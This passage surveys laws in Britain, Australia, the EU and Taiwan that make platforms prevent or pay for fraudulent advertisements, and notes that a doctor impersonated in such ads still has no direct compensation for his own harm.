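Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the largest services to prevent fraudulent advertisements and to remove them quickly, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Those duties depend on a register of services and a code of practice, and the regulator, Ofcom, had completed neither at the start of 2026. Australia passed a scams law in February 2025 with penalties of around A$50 million or more. The law requires companies to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, but only in industries that the government has designated. Ministers named social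 media among the first to be designated.

Some newer rules make platforms pay. EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 on a payments regulation under which a bank that refunds a defrauded customer could recover the money from a platform that knew of the fraudulent content and left it up. The regulation then still needed formal adoption and a transition period. Taiwan's 2024 fraud law requires advertising platforms to disclose who paid for an advertisement and whether it uses a generated image of a person. Platforms that ignore an order to remove an advertisement can share liability for a victim's loss. The government fined Meta NT$1 million, about US$33,000, in 2025 for missing disclosures.

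All of these payments go to the person who lost money. If 200 people each spent $300 on a supplement because a doctor appeared to recommend it, a bank can document their $60,000 loss. The doctor's harm is that patients wonder whether he really said it, and he has no bank transfer to prove that. To recover for his own loss, he still has to rely on likeness law and find an affiliate or a seller to sue.
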